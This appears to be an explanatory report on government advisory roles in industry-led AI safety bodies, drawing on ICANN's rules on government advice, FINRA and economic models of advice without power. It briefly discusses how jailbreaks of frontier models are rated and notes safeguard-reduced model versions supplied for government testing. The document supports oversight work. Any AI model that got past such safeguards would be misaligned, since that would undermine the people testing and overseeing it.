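# Government advisory roles inside industry-led AI safety bodies

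## What it means for a government to advise an industry body

A government has an advisory role in an industry-led body when its officials have advisory rights but no decision rights. An advisory right is a formal right to speak before the body decides something, and a decision right is the power to approve, block, change or impose a decision. An industry-led body is one in which the companies concerned choose most of the governing board. Such bodies exist in securities trading and, since 2023, in frontier AI, the usual term for the most capable current general-purpose models.

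The word "advisory" in a charter does not settle what an industry body owes its government adviser. Suppose an official from a national testing agency tells a group of AI companies that their draft standard for how much testing a model needs before release is too lax. The companies hear her objection, then vote to adopt the draft unchanged. They do not have to write back, give reasons, vote again or tell anyone that she objected, unless the body's own rules or some outside law require it.

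A case from November 2026 is near the bottom of the range. The Frontier Model Forum, a trade body of leading AI developers, released a method for rating jailbreaks, which are reproducible techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) covered the release on November 10. In its release notice, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the Forum invites outside experts and organizations to comment until December 21. It says it will review the comments "in consultation with our members" and work relevant input into a later version, but it does not commit to replying. A government official who commented this way would have the same standing as any other outside commenter.

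### Four organizations

Much of the evidence on how such roles work comes from four organizations. One is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit. Its mission includes coordinating the names at the top of the internet's domain name system, according to the *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022). Governments advise ICANN's board through a Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which has no vote on the board.

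The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for securities brokers in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of those rules before they take effect, so FINRA is an example of an industry body where the government has the final decision rather than an advisory role.

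The Frontier Model Forum dates from 2023, and its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Representatives of those companies make up its board, and the companies' fees pay for its work, according to the Forum's website.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) indicates that by late October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its record so far is under the older name.

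### A scale of government roles

Government roles run from a phone call to a statute. In ascending order of formal strength they are:

1. Informal contact. Officials and company staff talk, and no rule governs the talk. Anthropic drafted its own scale of jailbreak severity with feedback from what Anthropic called "our industry partners and the government".
2. Observer. Officials attend and read the papers, but nobody has to ask what they think. An official might listen while a working group settles a testing standard.
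3. Adviser. The body must hear officials before it decides. A forum's charter could, for instance, require it to send every draft standard to a named agency thirty days before the vote.
4. Adviser to whom the body must reply. ICANN's board, under the older bylaw that ICANN's *Annex 11* (2016) reproduces, had to tell the GAC when it meant to depart from the committee's advice, and state why.
5. Adviser whose advice takes a special majority to reject. ICANN's later bylaws let the board reject advice that the GAC adopts with no formal objection only by a vote of at least 60 percent, after which the board must look for a solution with the governments, according to Digital Watch's *GAC sessions on the implementation of new bylaws*.
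6. Approver of rules. The private body drafts and the agency decides, as the SEC does with FINRA.
7. Direct regulator. The government writes the rules itself. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data and prescribes national standards, an example that comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

When a government has only advisory rights, its objection can at most require the board to reach a special majority. A board with enough votes can still adopt a rule over that objection, whereas an agency with the power of approval can block the rule by withholding approval. How much a special majority adds depends partly on the size of the board. On a ten-member board, an ordinary majority is six votes, or 60 percent, so a 60 percent rule would change nothing, while a two-thirds rule would require seven votes.

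The scale ranks formal powers, and influence need not follow the same order. Anthropic's draft scored a jailbreak on capability gain, breadth of that gain, ease of weaponization and discoverability. The Forum's framework uses capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The close match suggests that Anthropic's draft contributed to the Forum's framework, which was put together by security experts from member companies, including Anthropic. If so, what officials told Anthropic may have shaped the industry's text before any comment period opened, or it may have had no effect. Anthropic's post does not describe what the officials asked for, and outsiders cannot tell how much influence this kind of informal contact has.

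### What the word "advisory" leaves open

The term "advisory" does not specify whether officials see the relevant information, whether anyone has to answer them, or whether the body faces consequences for rejecting their advice. An advisory role often has some of these features without the others.

CAISI knows more about unreleased AI models than most outsiders do, but it may have no power to make developers act on its findings. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before their public release. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. NIST describes the improvements it expects to follow as "voluntary",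 and its announcement mentions no duty on a developer to respond to a finding or hold back a release.

A right to a reply can be just as lopsided. ICANN's newer bylaws require the board to give reasons whenever it departs from Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) advice, even advice that some governments opposed, according to Digital Watch's *GAC discussions on issues related to ICANN accountability and new ICANN bylaws*. Reasons are useful to an adviser who can check them, but if an AI forum sent an agency a finished standard without the test results behind it, the agency could demand an explanation and would have little way of judging it.

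The consequences of refusing advice are the hardest of these to read off a charter, because many of them lie outside it. Some are procedural, such as a harder vote, a delay or a compulsory round of talks. Others depend on what the government could do outside the industry body. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of several large technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety, which he called "morally binding". It commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord also raises the possibility of turning those steps into law "over time". A company that dismisses advice from a government in that position takes a risk that no forum's rules mention. The same advice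 would carry less weight from a government that plainly could not pass a law, even if it held an identical seat.

*GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one*, from the trade outlet BTW Media, makes a similar point about ICANN. It rejects both "powerless" and "sovereign" as descriptions of the GAC and focuses on who can decide, what consequences refusal has, and whether the public can see the bargaining between advice and final action. Public visibility matters particularly for AI because a safety forum handles material that it cannot safely publish. A board that would be embarrassed to refuse advice in public may therefore face no consequences for refusing it in a closed meeting.

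### Why either side would want officials in the room

For the companies, the most practical attraction is threat intelligence. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (*FMF Information Sharing*). The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged jailbreak repositories and safety protocols, but it still lists structured channels that include governments as an aim. The lack of such channels matters because some of the attackers are states. Meserole told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents in cyber operations. Each developer sees only what such groups do on its own service, while intelligence agencies may know who they are and what they are after.

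Companies also have reason to want a government adviser because her involvement makes a safety standard look more legitimate. When companies write a standard alone, people may suspect that they wrote it to suit themselves. An official's presence reduces that suspicion even if she changes nothing in the standard, so she has reason to be careful about taking part.

Companies may also hope that having a government adviser makes their cooperation legally safer. Competitors who meet to agree on how they will behave have to worry about antitrust law, and an official's presence alone does not make their agreement lawful. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control rules. He also wanted to know when sensitive material that companies volunteer to an agency might become public. He did not ask for a government seat, and he urged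 policymakers to improve existing channels before creating new ones.

A government's first reason for wanting a seat is to learn about risks early. Policymakers' awareness of where AI's cyber capabilities were heading had been "relatively low", in Meserole's words, even though the trend had been visible for years. Incident reports would not fix this, because they arrive after the event. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* also describes them as typically flowing one way, from industry to an authority. CAISI's agreements already give it early access to individual models. A seat in a forum could also let it see what the companies tell one another and which standards they are about to agree on.

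The other reason for a government to advise an industry body is that it can influence companies without legislation. The September accord needed only a signing ceremony, while a statute would have had to pass Congress. But this kind of influence is also weak. Six weeks after the signing, the administration had not said how it would monitor what the companies did, ABC News reported.

That report also raises a doubt about who would fill the seat. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and in early November 2026 it had no permanent leader. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, described a request that its staff report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would politicize the center's findings, while others thought it might bring more prominence and money. The value of an advisory seat depends largely on what its occupant knows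 and is free to say, and a well-drafted charter can't provide either.

### When companies advise the government

Companies also advise governments, which is a different arrangement. Under the Biden administration, NIST set up a consortium to develop methods and standards for measuring the safety of AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum joined as a founding member, alongside civil society leaders and other AI experts. A public agency ran the process, and the companies were among its advisers.

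A more recent example is DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test that Scale AI built under a research agreement with CAISI. The government chose the subject. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to analyze the results and "ultimately make the policy decisions". By contrast, when a government advises an industry forum, officials may supply the analysis, but the companies make the decisions.

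Government advice to an industry body can look nearly identical on paper to industry advice to a government agency, but the recipients answer to different people. While the Forum was taking comments on its jailbreak framework, NIST was taking comments, until February 22, 2027, on a draft about evaluating how much AI systems help their users. Both accept comments from anyone. But NIST answers to elected officials for its final text, while the Forum answers to the companies that fund it. Evidence that companies' advice sways agencies is therefore a poor guide to whether agencies' advice would sway companies.

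### Where evidence can come from

The Forum's board has no government seat, so its record provides no direct evidence of whether one would help. The evidence has to come from theory and from similar cases, and each of these sources has a different weakness.

Formal models can isolate the basic problem of why anyone should heed advice they are free to ignore from someone whose interests differ from theirs, but they leave out most of what happens in a real boardroom. ICANN offers a real case. Its written rules give government advice a definite weight, and governments and the board have tested those rules in disputes. But ICANN is an unusual body that coordinates domain names, so general claims based on it need to be checked against other industries in which officials advise. FINRA's record helps to separate the effect of government power from the effect of government presence, and it also bears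 on 2026 proposals for a FINRA-style body for AI.

Dealings between AI developers and governments since 2023 help show how much a formal seat with a right to speak would add. It may add little if companies already change course when officials ask them privately, or if they refuse even officials who have tested their models. Research on capture is needed because officials and companies can influence each other. Officials who sit with companies for years may come to see risks as the companies do, and officials may also use a private body to get results that they could not lawfully or openly impose. US law limits what officials may do inside such a body, and could rule out a design that the rest of the evidence favors.

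## What formal models predict about advice without power

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied advice that the listener is free to ignore, usually with managers, investors or stockbrokers in mind. Their models also apply to a government official who tells AI companies that a draft testing standard is too lax. They show when the companies would have their own reasons to listen to her and when her advice would have no effect.

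### Advice from an interested party

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who has information that a receiver needs. She sends him a message, and he then takes an action that affects them both. Their interests differ somewhat, he cannot check the message, and sending it has no direct effect on her payoff. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

Suppose a government official knows how dangerous a new AI model is, and the board of an industry body has to decide how much testing to require. The official always wants a bit more testing than the board would choose if it knew what she knows. If the board took her at her word, she would overstate the danger to get the extra testing. The board expects this and discounts what she says, which gives her a reason to overstate it further, so the board can't rely on precise claims. She can still credibly report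 a rough category, such as "low" or "high", if the categories are so wide that moving up one would get her more testing than she wants.

In the standard case, the danger x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The board chooses a level of testing a, and its loss is (a − x)², so its ideal is a = x. The official's loss is (a − x − b)², so her ideal is x + b, and b measures how far apart their aims are. Each message tells the board only which interval x lies in, and the board sets a at the midpoint of that interval. When x is on the boundary between two intervals, the official must be indifferent between the two messages, so x + b must be halfway between the two midpoints. Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it, as Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) set out in *Truthful AI Advisors*.

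This limits the number of possible messages. If there are N intervals and the shortest has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L must be positive, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1.

When the gap b is 0.05, the official can convey at most three distinct messages, because three give 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is below the limit of 1, and four give 1.2. The three intervals have lengths of about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, so the cut points are at about 0.133 and 0.467, and the board responds with testing levels of about 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. When b is 0.25, two messages give exactly 1, which is not below the limit, so the official can convey nothing at that gap or any larger one.

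The intervals are uneven. "High" covers 0.467 to 1, more than half the range, while "low" covers only the bottom 13 percent. An official known to lean towards caution therefore gives more precise information when she says that a model is fairly safe than when she raises an alarm.

When companies inform officials, the bias runs the other way, and warnings become more precise than reassurances. A company that wants slightly less testing than the official does has cut points at 0.533 and 0.867. The official learns that x is above 0.867 if the company admits to serious danger, but only that x is below 0.533 if it says the model is fine.

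Even this rough advice helps the board, cutting its average loss from 1/12, or about 0.083, with no advice to about 0.016 with three messages. But the board would lose only b², or 0.0025, if it let the official decide. At b = 0.25, where her advice is useless, the board would still lose less by letting her decide (0.0625) than by acting with no information. So a board that insists on keeping the decision can lose information by doing so. The comparison favors the official, though, because the model assumes that she knows x exactly and that the board knows nothing.

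These figures also describe the best outcome that a single round of cheap talk can produce. There is always another equilibrium in which the board ignores the official, who expects this and says nothing useful. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired errors in the proof of the underlying theorem and confirmed the result.

It is less clear whether people behave this way. In the laboratory studies that Hasani Balyani and colleagues review, people share less information as their aims diverge, as predicted, but they often share more than the theory allows. When the researchers gave the sender's role to eight AI language models, the models mostly announced the true number plus their own bias, so a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it. The theory may underestimate how much senders reveal when they have little at stake, but company lawyers and government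 officials have more at stake.

The model also does not apply to anything the official can prove. If she brings a working jailbreak, the company can run it and confirm that it works. She cannot prove in the same way how much testing is enough or what a foreign hacking group intends to do next. On those questions, her known leanings will affect how the board interprets her advice.

### Formal and real authority

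Crawford and Sobel took the adviser's knowledge as given. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) examines how each side acquires information and how that affects control. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss may overrule a subordinate, but if she has not learned enough to choose well herself, she does best to accept his recommendation. He then has real authority without formal authority. In an industry forum, the board has formal authority, and the government adviser is in the subordinate's position.

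Let E be the probability that the board learns what each option would bring, and e the probability that the official does. The board gains B from its own favorite option and, on average, a fraction α of B from the official's favorite. Before the cost of investigating, the board can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

With probability E, the board is informed and chooses the option it prefers, whatever the official advises. With probability (1 − E)e, only the official is informed, and the board follows her advice. This second probability is the official's real authority. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

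How often the official decides in practice can vary widely, as two invented examples show. If the board is informed 90 percent of the time and the official 30 percent, she decides 3 percent of the time. On a question about state-backed hackers, the board might be informed 20 percent of the time and an official with access to classified intelligence 80 percent, in which case she decides 64 percent of the time.

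An adviser who gets her facts from the companies has less real authority than the formula suggests. Multiplying (1 − E) by e is correct only if the two sides learn independently. If everything she knows came from the board's own members, she is never informed when they are uninformed, and her real authority is zero however well they brief her. CAISI's own tests of unreleased models are valuable for this reason.

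Classified knowledge can reverse the position, but an official may be unable to share the evidence for it. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other side can verify at once, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. An official who is not allowed to show the board her intelligence can offer only soft information. In the model, the board follows her anyway because it expects to gain something from her preferred option and nothing from inaction. That assumption fails if she wants to delay a release by six months. A company that stands to lose heavily from the delay would want proof.

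In the model, an adviser also has little reason to become well informed. If V is what she gains from getting her way, she keeps investigating until the cost of learning a little more equals (1 − E)V, which shrinks as the board becomes better informed. An agency that expects AI companies to overrule it has better uses for its few technical staff than reading the forum's drafts.

There is also an argument for purely advisory roles, because companies have more reason to inform officials who cannot overrule them. Suppose the government has the right to decide and the company has the information. If officials are informed, they choose for themselves, and the company expects a fraction β of its best outcome. If officials are uninformed, the company has a probability e of being informed and getting its own way. It therefore gains from briefing them only if β is greater than e. AI developers know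 their own models well, so e is close to 1 and the condition will rarely hold. When the company keeps the right to decide, officials cannot use what they learn to overrule it, so informing them can only help the company.

The benefit to the company is small, however, because it is proportional to (1 − e)β, which is also close to zero for a company that already knows nearly everything it needs. A modest fear of leaks would therefore be enough to keep it from sharing information. Aghion and Tirole doubt that the result would survive some extensions of the model. In any case, a government adviser usually works for a state that can legislate, and companies will consider that when deciding what to tell her.

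Even with formal power, a boss who has too many subordinates, or too little time before a decision, ends up approving proposals she has not understood. An agency with the power to approve an AI forum's rules could do the same if it had few experts and new models arrived every few weeks.

### Self-regulation with a government behind it

Aghion and Tirole's adviser influences decisions only through her knowledge. A government can also influence an industry body through the threat of action against it. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models this threat for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) such as FINRA.

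A broker invests a client's money, and the client cannot see whether the return was high or low, so the broker can report a high return as low and keep the difference. A penalty if an investigation catches him and a success fee for reporting a high return both discourage this. The self-regulatory organization (SRO) decides how often to investigate brokers who report low returns, and it wants its members to earn as much as possible. Members earn more when investigations are rare, because clients then have to pay large fees to keep brokers honest.

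In a simplified version of the model, where the broker is neutral about risk and loses everything if caught, the fee must be at least (1 − p)(H − L). The probability of an investigation is p, and H and L are the high and low returns. With returns of 200 and 20, the fee must be about 122 when p is 32 percent, but only about 59 when p is 67 percent. The SRO does not lower p all the way to zero, because some clients would take their money elsewhere.

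The extended model includes a government that cares about clients and can investigate brokers itself. The government acts after the SRO has chosen its investigation rate, p, and each investigation costs the government more than it would cost the SRO. If the government would investigate more often than the SRO would on its own, the SRO raises p to exactly the rate the government would have chosen, so the government has no reason to step in. The SRO's members prefer this to government investigations, whose higher costs fall on clients and drive some of them away.

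Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, put numbers on the model. In their main case the SRO would choose 32 percent if left alone, and the government would choose 67 percent. The SRO has to compare these outcomes:

| SRO investigates | Government's best reply | Members' payoff | Clients' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 8 | 6 |
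| 32% | A further 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | 0% | 11 | 13 |

The SRO does best at 67 percent. Without a government, it would have stayed at 32 percent, with payoffs of 17 for members and 7 for clients.

If the government can only recommend 67 percent and cannot investigate anyone, the SRO's calculation does not change and it returns to 32 percent. Pure advice has no effect in this model because the SRO already knows what the government wants. The government and the SRO disagree about who should gain, and new facts would not settle that.

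The threat also depends on the government's capacity to investigate. When Van Koten and Ortmann raised the government's cost per investigation from 40 to 55, the investigation rate it would choose on its own fell from 67 to 54 percent, so the SRO had less to pre-empt. For the same reason, an AI forum could pre-empt a thinly staffed agency with a weaker standard.

They also tested the model on 168 people in Prague, who played the SRO or the government over ten rounds. By the last rounds, 50 to 60 percent of pairs reached an outcome that the theory predicts, compared with the 11 percent expected from random choice in the basic version. These results give the logic decent support, but the players could see the payoffs, and the government could always act. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an AI company would fear a legislature that has not passed anything yet.

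A broker's clients can leave if enforcement is too lax, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have been any developer's customers. AI developers do have a reason to police one another, because one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). The paper still expects them to take too little care, since each gains by skimping on safety while its competitors bear most of the harm. It suggests that compulsory insurance could push developers into a self-regulatory regime with government backing.

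*Beyond Training* (2026) also casts doubt on industry acting alone. It rates how governance mechanisms for AI models in use would fare under four political scenarios, and self-regulation is the weakest of the four. Three mechanisms fail completely under self-regulation because they need a trusted outside verifier. These ratings are judgments, and the self-regulation scenario excludes by definition any consortium with accredited laboratories or independent auditors. The paper accepts that such a consortium could do better.

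### When advice has force

The models suggest that a body will heed advice it is free to reject if its interests are close to the adviser's, if the adviser knows something it does not, or if she has some power to act when it refuses. Close interests and knowledge work best together. An official who agrees with the companies but has nothing new to tell them will not change their decisions, and one with valuable information will struggle to persuade them if they think she wants to slow them down whatever the evidence. An official with power to act can influence a body even if it has learned nothing from her and disagrees with her aims.

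But power can also make an adviser harder to believe. In *Words Speak Louder without Actions*, Levit (2020) found that an adviser's power to intervene limits how well she can communicate what she privately knows. This can leave her worse off, especially when intervening does her little harm. An earlier version, *Governing Through Communication and Intervention* (2014), finds that power helps only when intervention harms the advised party a lot relative to the adviser. One possible explanation is that a company can ignore a warning to find out whether the official is serious enough to act on it. The company risks little by waiting if her intervention would be mild, but it has good reason to heed the first warning if the intervention would be ruinous.

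This is consistent with DeMarzo and colleagues, in whose model the government has no private information to share and acts only through threats. But it suggests that the right arrangement depends on what officials contribute. If they mainly contribute intelligence about attackers, a mild power to intervene could do more harm than good. If they mainly push for a stricter standard, advice without power will probably achieve very little.

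Advisers without formal power can still have some leverage if they are able to go public. In *Soft Shareholder Activism*, Levit (2018) studied investors who cannot force a company's board to act, and found that the threat of a public campaign helps them communicate with the board. An official bound by an AI forum's confidentiality rules would lose much of that leverage.

### What the models leave out

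Probably the most serious omission in the basic models is that the parties meet only once, while an AI forum would meet for years. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) analyzes Crawford and Sobel's standard case when very patient players repeat it indefinitely. Even when their aims are enormously far apart, the receiver's average loss can be as low as about 0.017, almost as low as the 0.016 from a single exchange with b = 0.05. This best case depends on both sides caring about the distant future, so an agency whose leadership keeps changing may not be able to sustain it.

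These models also omit reputation, and adding it can weaken the case for oversight. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty let clients also punish a dishonest agent through his reputation. They found that a self-regulatory organization's investigations can crowd out those reputational penalties and leave clients worse off. An official's seat in an AI forum could have a similar effect if customers and journalists took it as a reason to stop checking.

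The models also hold each side's aims constant, so they cannot describe officials who gradually adopt the companies' outlook, which is the concern of capture theory. And they treat the industry body as a single decision-maker, but a real board might include a company that already does the extra testing and would welcome an official's help in imposing it on its rivals.

Finally, the basic models include only one government. Aghion and Tirole briefly consider a subordinate with several bosses. The bosses may leave monitoring to one another, and the subordinate may play them off against each other, although conflict among the bosses can also make a veto more likely. Governments that only advise have no veto. If American and European officials gave an AI forum conflicting advice, the board could follow whichever advice it preferred and truthfully say it had listened to a government.

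## How ICANN's rules give weight to government advice

ICANN handles conflicting government advice by giving extra weight only to advice that no government formally objects to. Section 12.2 of its bylaws sets out the board's obligations to the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC).

### The procedure, step by step

The board's duties begin before the governments have advised anything. Under ICANN's bylaws, in the version of June 2022, the board must notify the GAC's chair in good time of any proposal that raises public policy issues and is open for public comment. The GAC can also raise a matter unprompted. Either way, it must put its advice in a clear written statement and give its reasons. The procedure then has up to five steps:

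1. The board must take the advice "duly" into account, both when a policy is in draft and when the board adopts it.
2. If the board decides to do something inconsistent with the advice, it must tell the GAC and explain why.
3. If the GAC adopted the advice by consensus, the board can reject it only by a vote of at least 60 percent.
4. After such a vote, the board and the GAC must try in good faith to find a solution that both accept.
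5. If they find none, the board can go ahead, but its final decision must give its reasons for not following the advice.

The board's final statement does not affect governments' own rights and duties on public policy, so a government whose advice the board rejects can still pass a law at home.

Section 12.2 does not define "duly", set a deadline for the talks or provide a mediator. The first two steps give governments little special treatment, because the board must answer formal advice from all its advisory committees, including those for security specialists and ordinary internet users, and explain what it did and why. The special vote and the compulsory talks apply only to government advice.

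Any refusal is likely to be public, though. ICANN must post board resolutions on its website by the end of the second business day after a meeting. The rule exempts matters such as personnel and legal affairs, and directors can withhold other items only by a three-quarters vote. An AI safety forum would probably need much wider exceptions.

### What 60 percent means in votes

ICANN's board has 16 voting directors. When all of them are present, an ordinary majority is nine votes, but rejecting the governments' consensus advice requires 60 percent, which works out to ten. Seven directors can therefore block a rejection by refusing to support it, whereas an ordinary majority rule would require eight.

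Attendance has little effect on the gap between an ordinary majority and 60 percent. The bylaws count only the directors present unless a clause specifies "of all Directors", and the 60 percent clause does not. With 12 directors present, an ordinary majority is seven votes and 60 percent is eight. With ten present, both are six. The rule would also add nothing on a board with one vote for each of the Frontier Model Forum's six member companies, where an ordinary majority, 60 percent and two-thirds all come to four votes.

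The extra vote is probably harder to get at ICANN than it would be in a trade body, because ICANN's directors are chosen in different ways. A nominating committee picks eight. The groups responsible for internet addresses, country domains and generic domains pick two each, internet users pick one, and the chief executive has the last seat. Domain companies do not choose most of the board, so ICANN is less "industry-led" than an AI forum run by its members. On a board of competitors who all dislike the same piece of advice, the tenth vote might be as easy to get as the ninth.

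The 60 percent clause also protects advice against an action better than advice to take one. If nine of the 16 directors want to approve a new domain that the GAC has advised against by consensus, they are one vote short of rejecting the advice, so the domain does not go ahead. If the GAC instead asks ICANN to impose a new safeguard on domain companies and nine directors oppose it, they cannot reject the advice, but the other seven cannot adopt it either. The clause does not make advice take effect when a vote to reject it fails. Under California law the board can decide things only by voting, a point that CCWG-Accountability, the working group that drafted the clause, welcomed as a helpful clarification in early 2016.

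So the rule is probably better at stopping the board from acting than at making it act. This matters for AI because an official who wants a stricter testing standard needs the forum to adopt it, and if the board is deadlocked, the companies carry on as before.

### Who sits on the GAC, and when it has consensus

The GAC is open to all national governments, to what the bylaws call distinct economies and, by invitation, to multinational and treaty organizations. By 2025 it had more than 180 members and several dozen observer organizations. Each member appoints one representative, who must hold an official post and work mainly on public policy. Observers can join discussions but cannot vote, under the GAC's *Operating Principles* (2025).

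Those principles follow the United Nations in defining consensus as general agreement "in the absence of any formal objection". A government that says nothing therefore counts as agreeing. Absent governments cannot vote by proxy, and decisions stand without them. The quorum for decisions is one-third of the members, so sixty would be enough in a committee of 180. Advice may therefore count as consensus even if most governments do not actively support it.

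Any government, large or small, can remove the special status of a piece of GAC advice by formally objecting to it, though none can veto the board's decisions. If 179 governments support the advice and one objects, the chair passes the full range of views to the board. The board must still consider what the GAC tells it and explain any departure from GAC advice, but it can reject the advice with nine votes and does not have to hold talks afterward. A company that fears the GAC's advice may therefore need to persuade only one government to object.

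The GAC also appoints a liaison to the board each year. The liaison attends board meetings, joins the discussion and, under conditions the board sets, sees the directors' papers. The liaison has no vote, and the bylaws bar government officials from the voting seats. A liaison can correct a misreading of the GAC's advice before directors vote on it and tell governments which objections the board takes seriously. But a liaison who learns mostly from the board's own papers has little real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense.

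### How the rule came about

ICANN's first bylaws, adopted in 1998, gave government advice much less weight than the current ones do. The board had to notify the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) of proposals on which it was seeking comments and consider any response before acting, but it did not have to explain its decisions to governments or negotiate with them.

In early 2002, ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, proposed letting governments nominate a third of the board. ICANN instead strengthened the advisory role of its Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) when it reorganized that year. The new bylaws of December 2002 required the board to give reasons for departing from GAC advice, to try in good faith to find a mutually acceptable solution, and to explain itself again if they could not find one. These duties covered all GAC advice, but the board could still reject any of it by an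 ordinary majority.

At a 2011 meeting in Brussels, ICANN's board and its Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) argued over what counted as a formal consultation under the bylaws, a dispute that CircleID's *Concerns About ICANN's Bylaws Shouldn't Bog Down Board/GAC Discussions* treats as pointless. That April, a post in CircleID (2011) suggested that the board "shall adopt" consensus advice unless more than 66 percent voted otherwise. That wording would have been stronger than the present clause in one respect, because a board without the votes to reject a new safeguard would have had to introduce it.

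In August 2014 the board proposed its own amendment. ICANN's *Proposed Bylaws Amendments* (2014) would have required two-thirds of all directors eligible to vote to support any final decision not to follow GAC advice. With 16 eligible directors, that meant 11 votes, regardless of how many attended. If only 12 attended, any two could have blocked a rejection. The amendment drew heavy criticism in the public comments, and the board did not adopt it.

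In March 2014 the US government announced that it would give up its supervision of the domain name system's central records, on condition that no government-led body took its place. ICANN's participants set up a group called CCWG-Accountability to decide how to hold the board accountable once US supervision ended. The group tested its ideas against a list of hypothetical crises, one of which, "Stress Test 18", concerned the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC).

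If governments dropped consensus and adopted advice by majority vote, a majority could, for example, advise ICANN to restrict free expression online, and the 2002 rules would require the board to negotiate over that advice. Switching to majority voting would not be hard. The GAC's current principles let a simple majority of the members present start a revision of the principles, and a second simple majority can approve it after 60 days of consultation.

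The working group's answer was to write the UN definition of consensus into ICANN's own bylaws and to reserve the duty to negotiate for advice that met it. The GAC could still change its working methods, but majority advice would no longer oblige the board to negotiate. Many governments saw this as a loss, and the higher voting threshold was part of what they got in return. The drafts show how the bargain moved:

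| Version | Advice with special status | Votes to reject, 16 directors present |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 bylaws | None | 9 |
| 2014 proposal | All GAC advice | 11 |
| "Broad support" draft | Advice with no significant objection | 9 |
| Two-tier draft | Full consensus | 11 |
| | A very small minority objects | 9 |
| 2016 rule | Full consensus | 10 |

Under the "broad support" draft, found on ICANN's working group pages, advice would have kept its status if one government objected, but a simple majority of the board could still have rejected it. The two-tier draft, also among ICANN's working papers, would have let a simple majority reject near-consensus advice, which is no added protection because the board needs a majority to decide anything. For full-consensus advice, an earlier CCWG-Accountability text recommended requiring two-thirds of the board to reject it, before the group settled on 60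 percent in February 2016.

The GAC never reached consensus on the recommendation, but in March 2016 it reported that it did not object to sending the whole package to the board. The new bylaws came into force that October, when US supervision ended. The amendments that ICANN (2026) put out for comment in February 2026 concerned reviews and the oversight of its technical functions, not the rule on GAC advice.

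### Whether the threshold is a veto

Critics of the 2014 proposal objected to the principle of a special threshold as much as to the number. The Daily Signal, then the Heritage Foundation's news outlet, argued that government advice was "just advice" and that governments had no privileged position in getting it accepted. It argued that the amendment would give them one and so threaten ICANN's independence. According to the same article, the board had already decided informally not to reject GAC advice without two-thirds support, but it could drop that practice more easily than a bylaw.

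DotConnectAfrica Trust, an applicant for .africa, also urged the board to reject the amendment (*DCA Trust Strongly Urges ICANN Board Not to Adopt the Proposed Amendment*, CircleID, 2014). The trust had a direct interest because the GAC had advised against its application.

Governments had a reasonable defense of the 60 percent threshold for rejecting the GAC's advice. The bylaws recognize that governments are responsible for public policy, and they set a higher threshold for rejecting some policy recommendations from ICANN's generic domains group, in which domain companies have a large say. If a supermajority of that group's council backs a recommendation, the board must adopt it unless more than two-thirds of directors vote against it.

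Governments that opposed the 2016 settlement, including France and Brazil, also thought it marginalized states while giving others more power. Some objected to outsiders defining how the GAC must reach agreement. Their complaint has some merit because the definition lets one government remove the extra weight from advice that all the others support. But the alternative would have required the board to negotiate over whatever a majority of governments wanted, even if that majority had little interest in an open internet.

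Under the 60 percent rule, ten directors can reject even unanimous government advice, and governments cannot cast any of the seven votes that would stop them, so the rule falls short of a veto. It matters most when the board is already closely divided. Otherwise, any influence that governments have must come from the talks, the publicity or what they might do outside ICANN.

### The limit on governments in return

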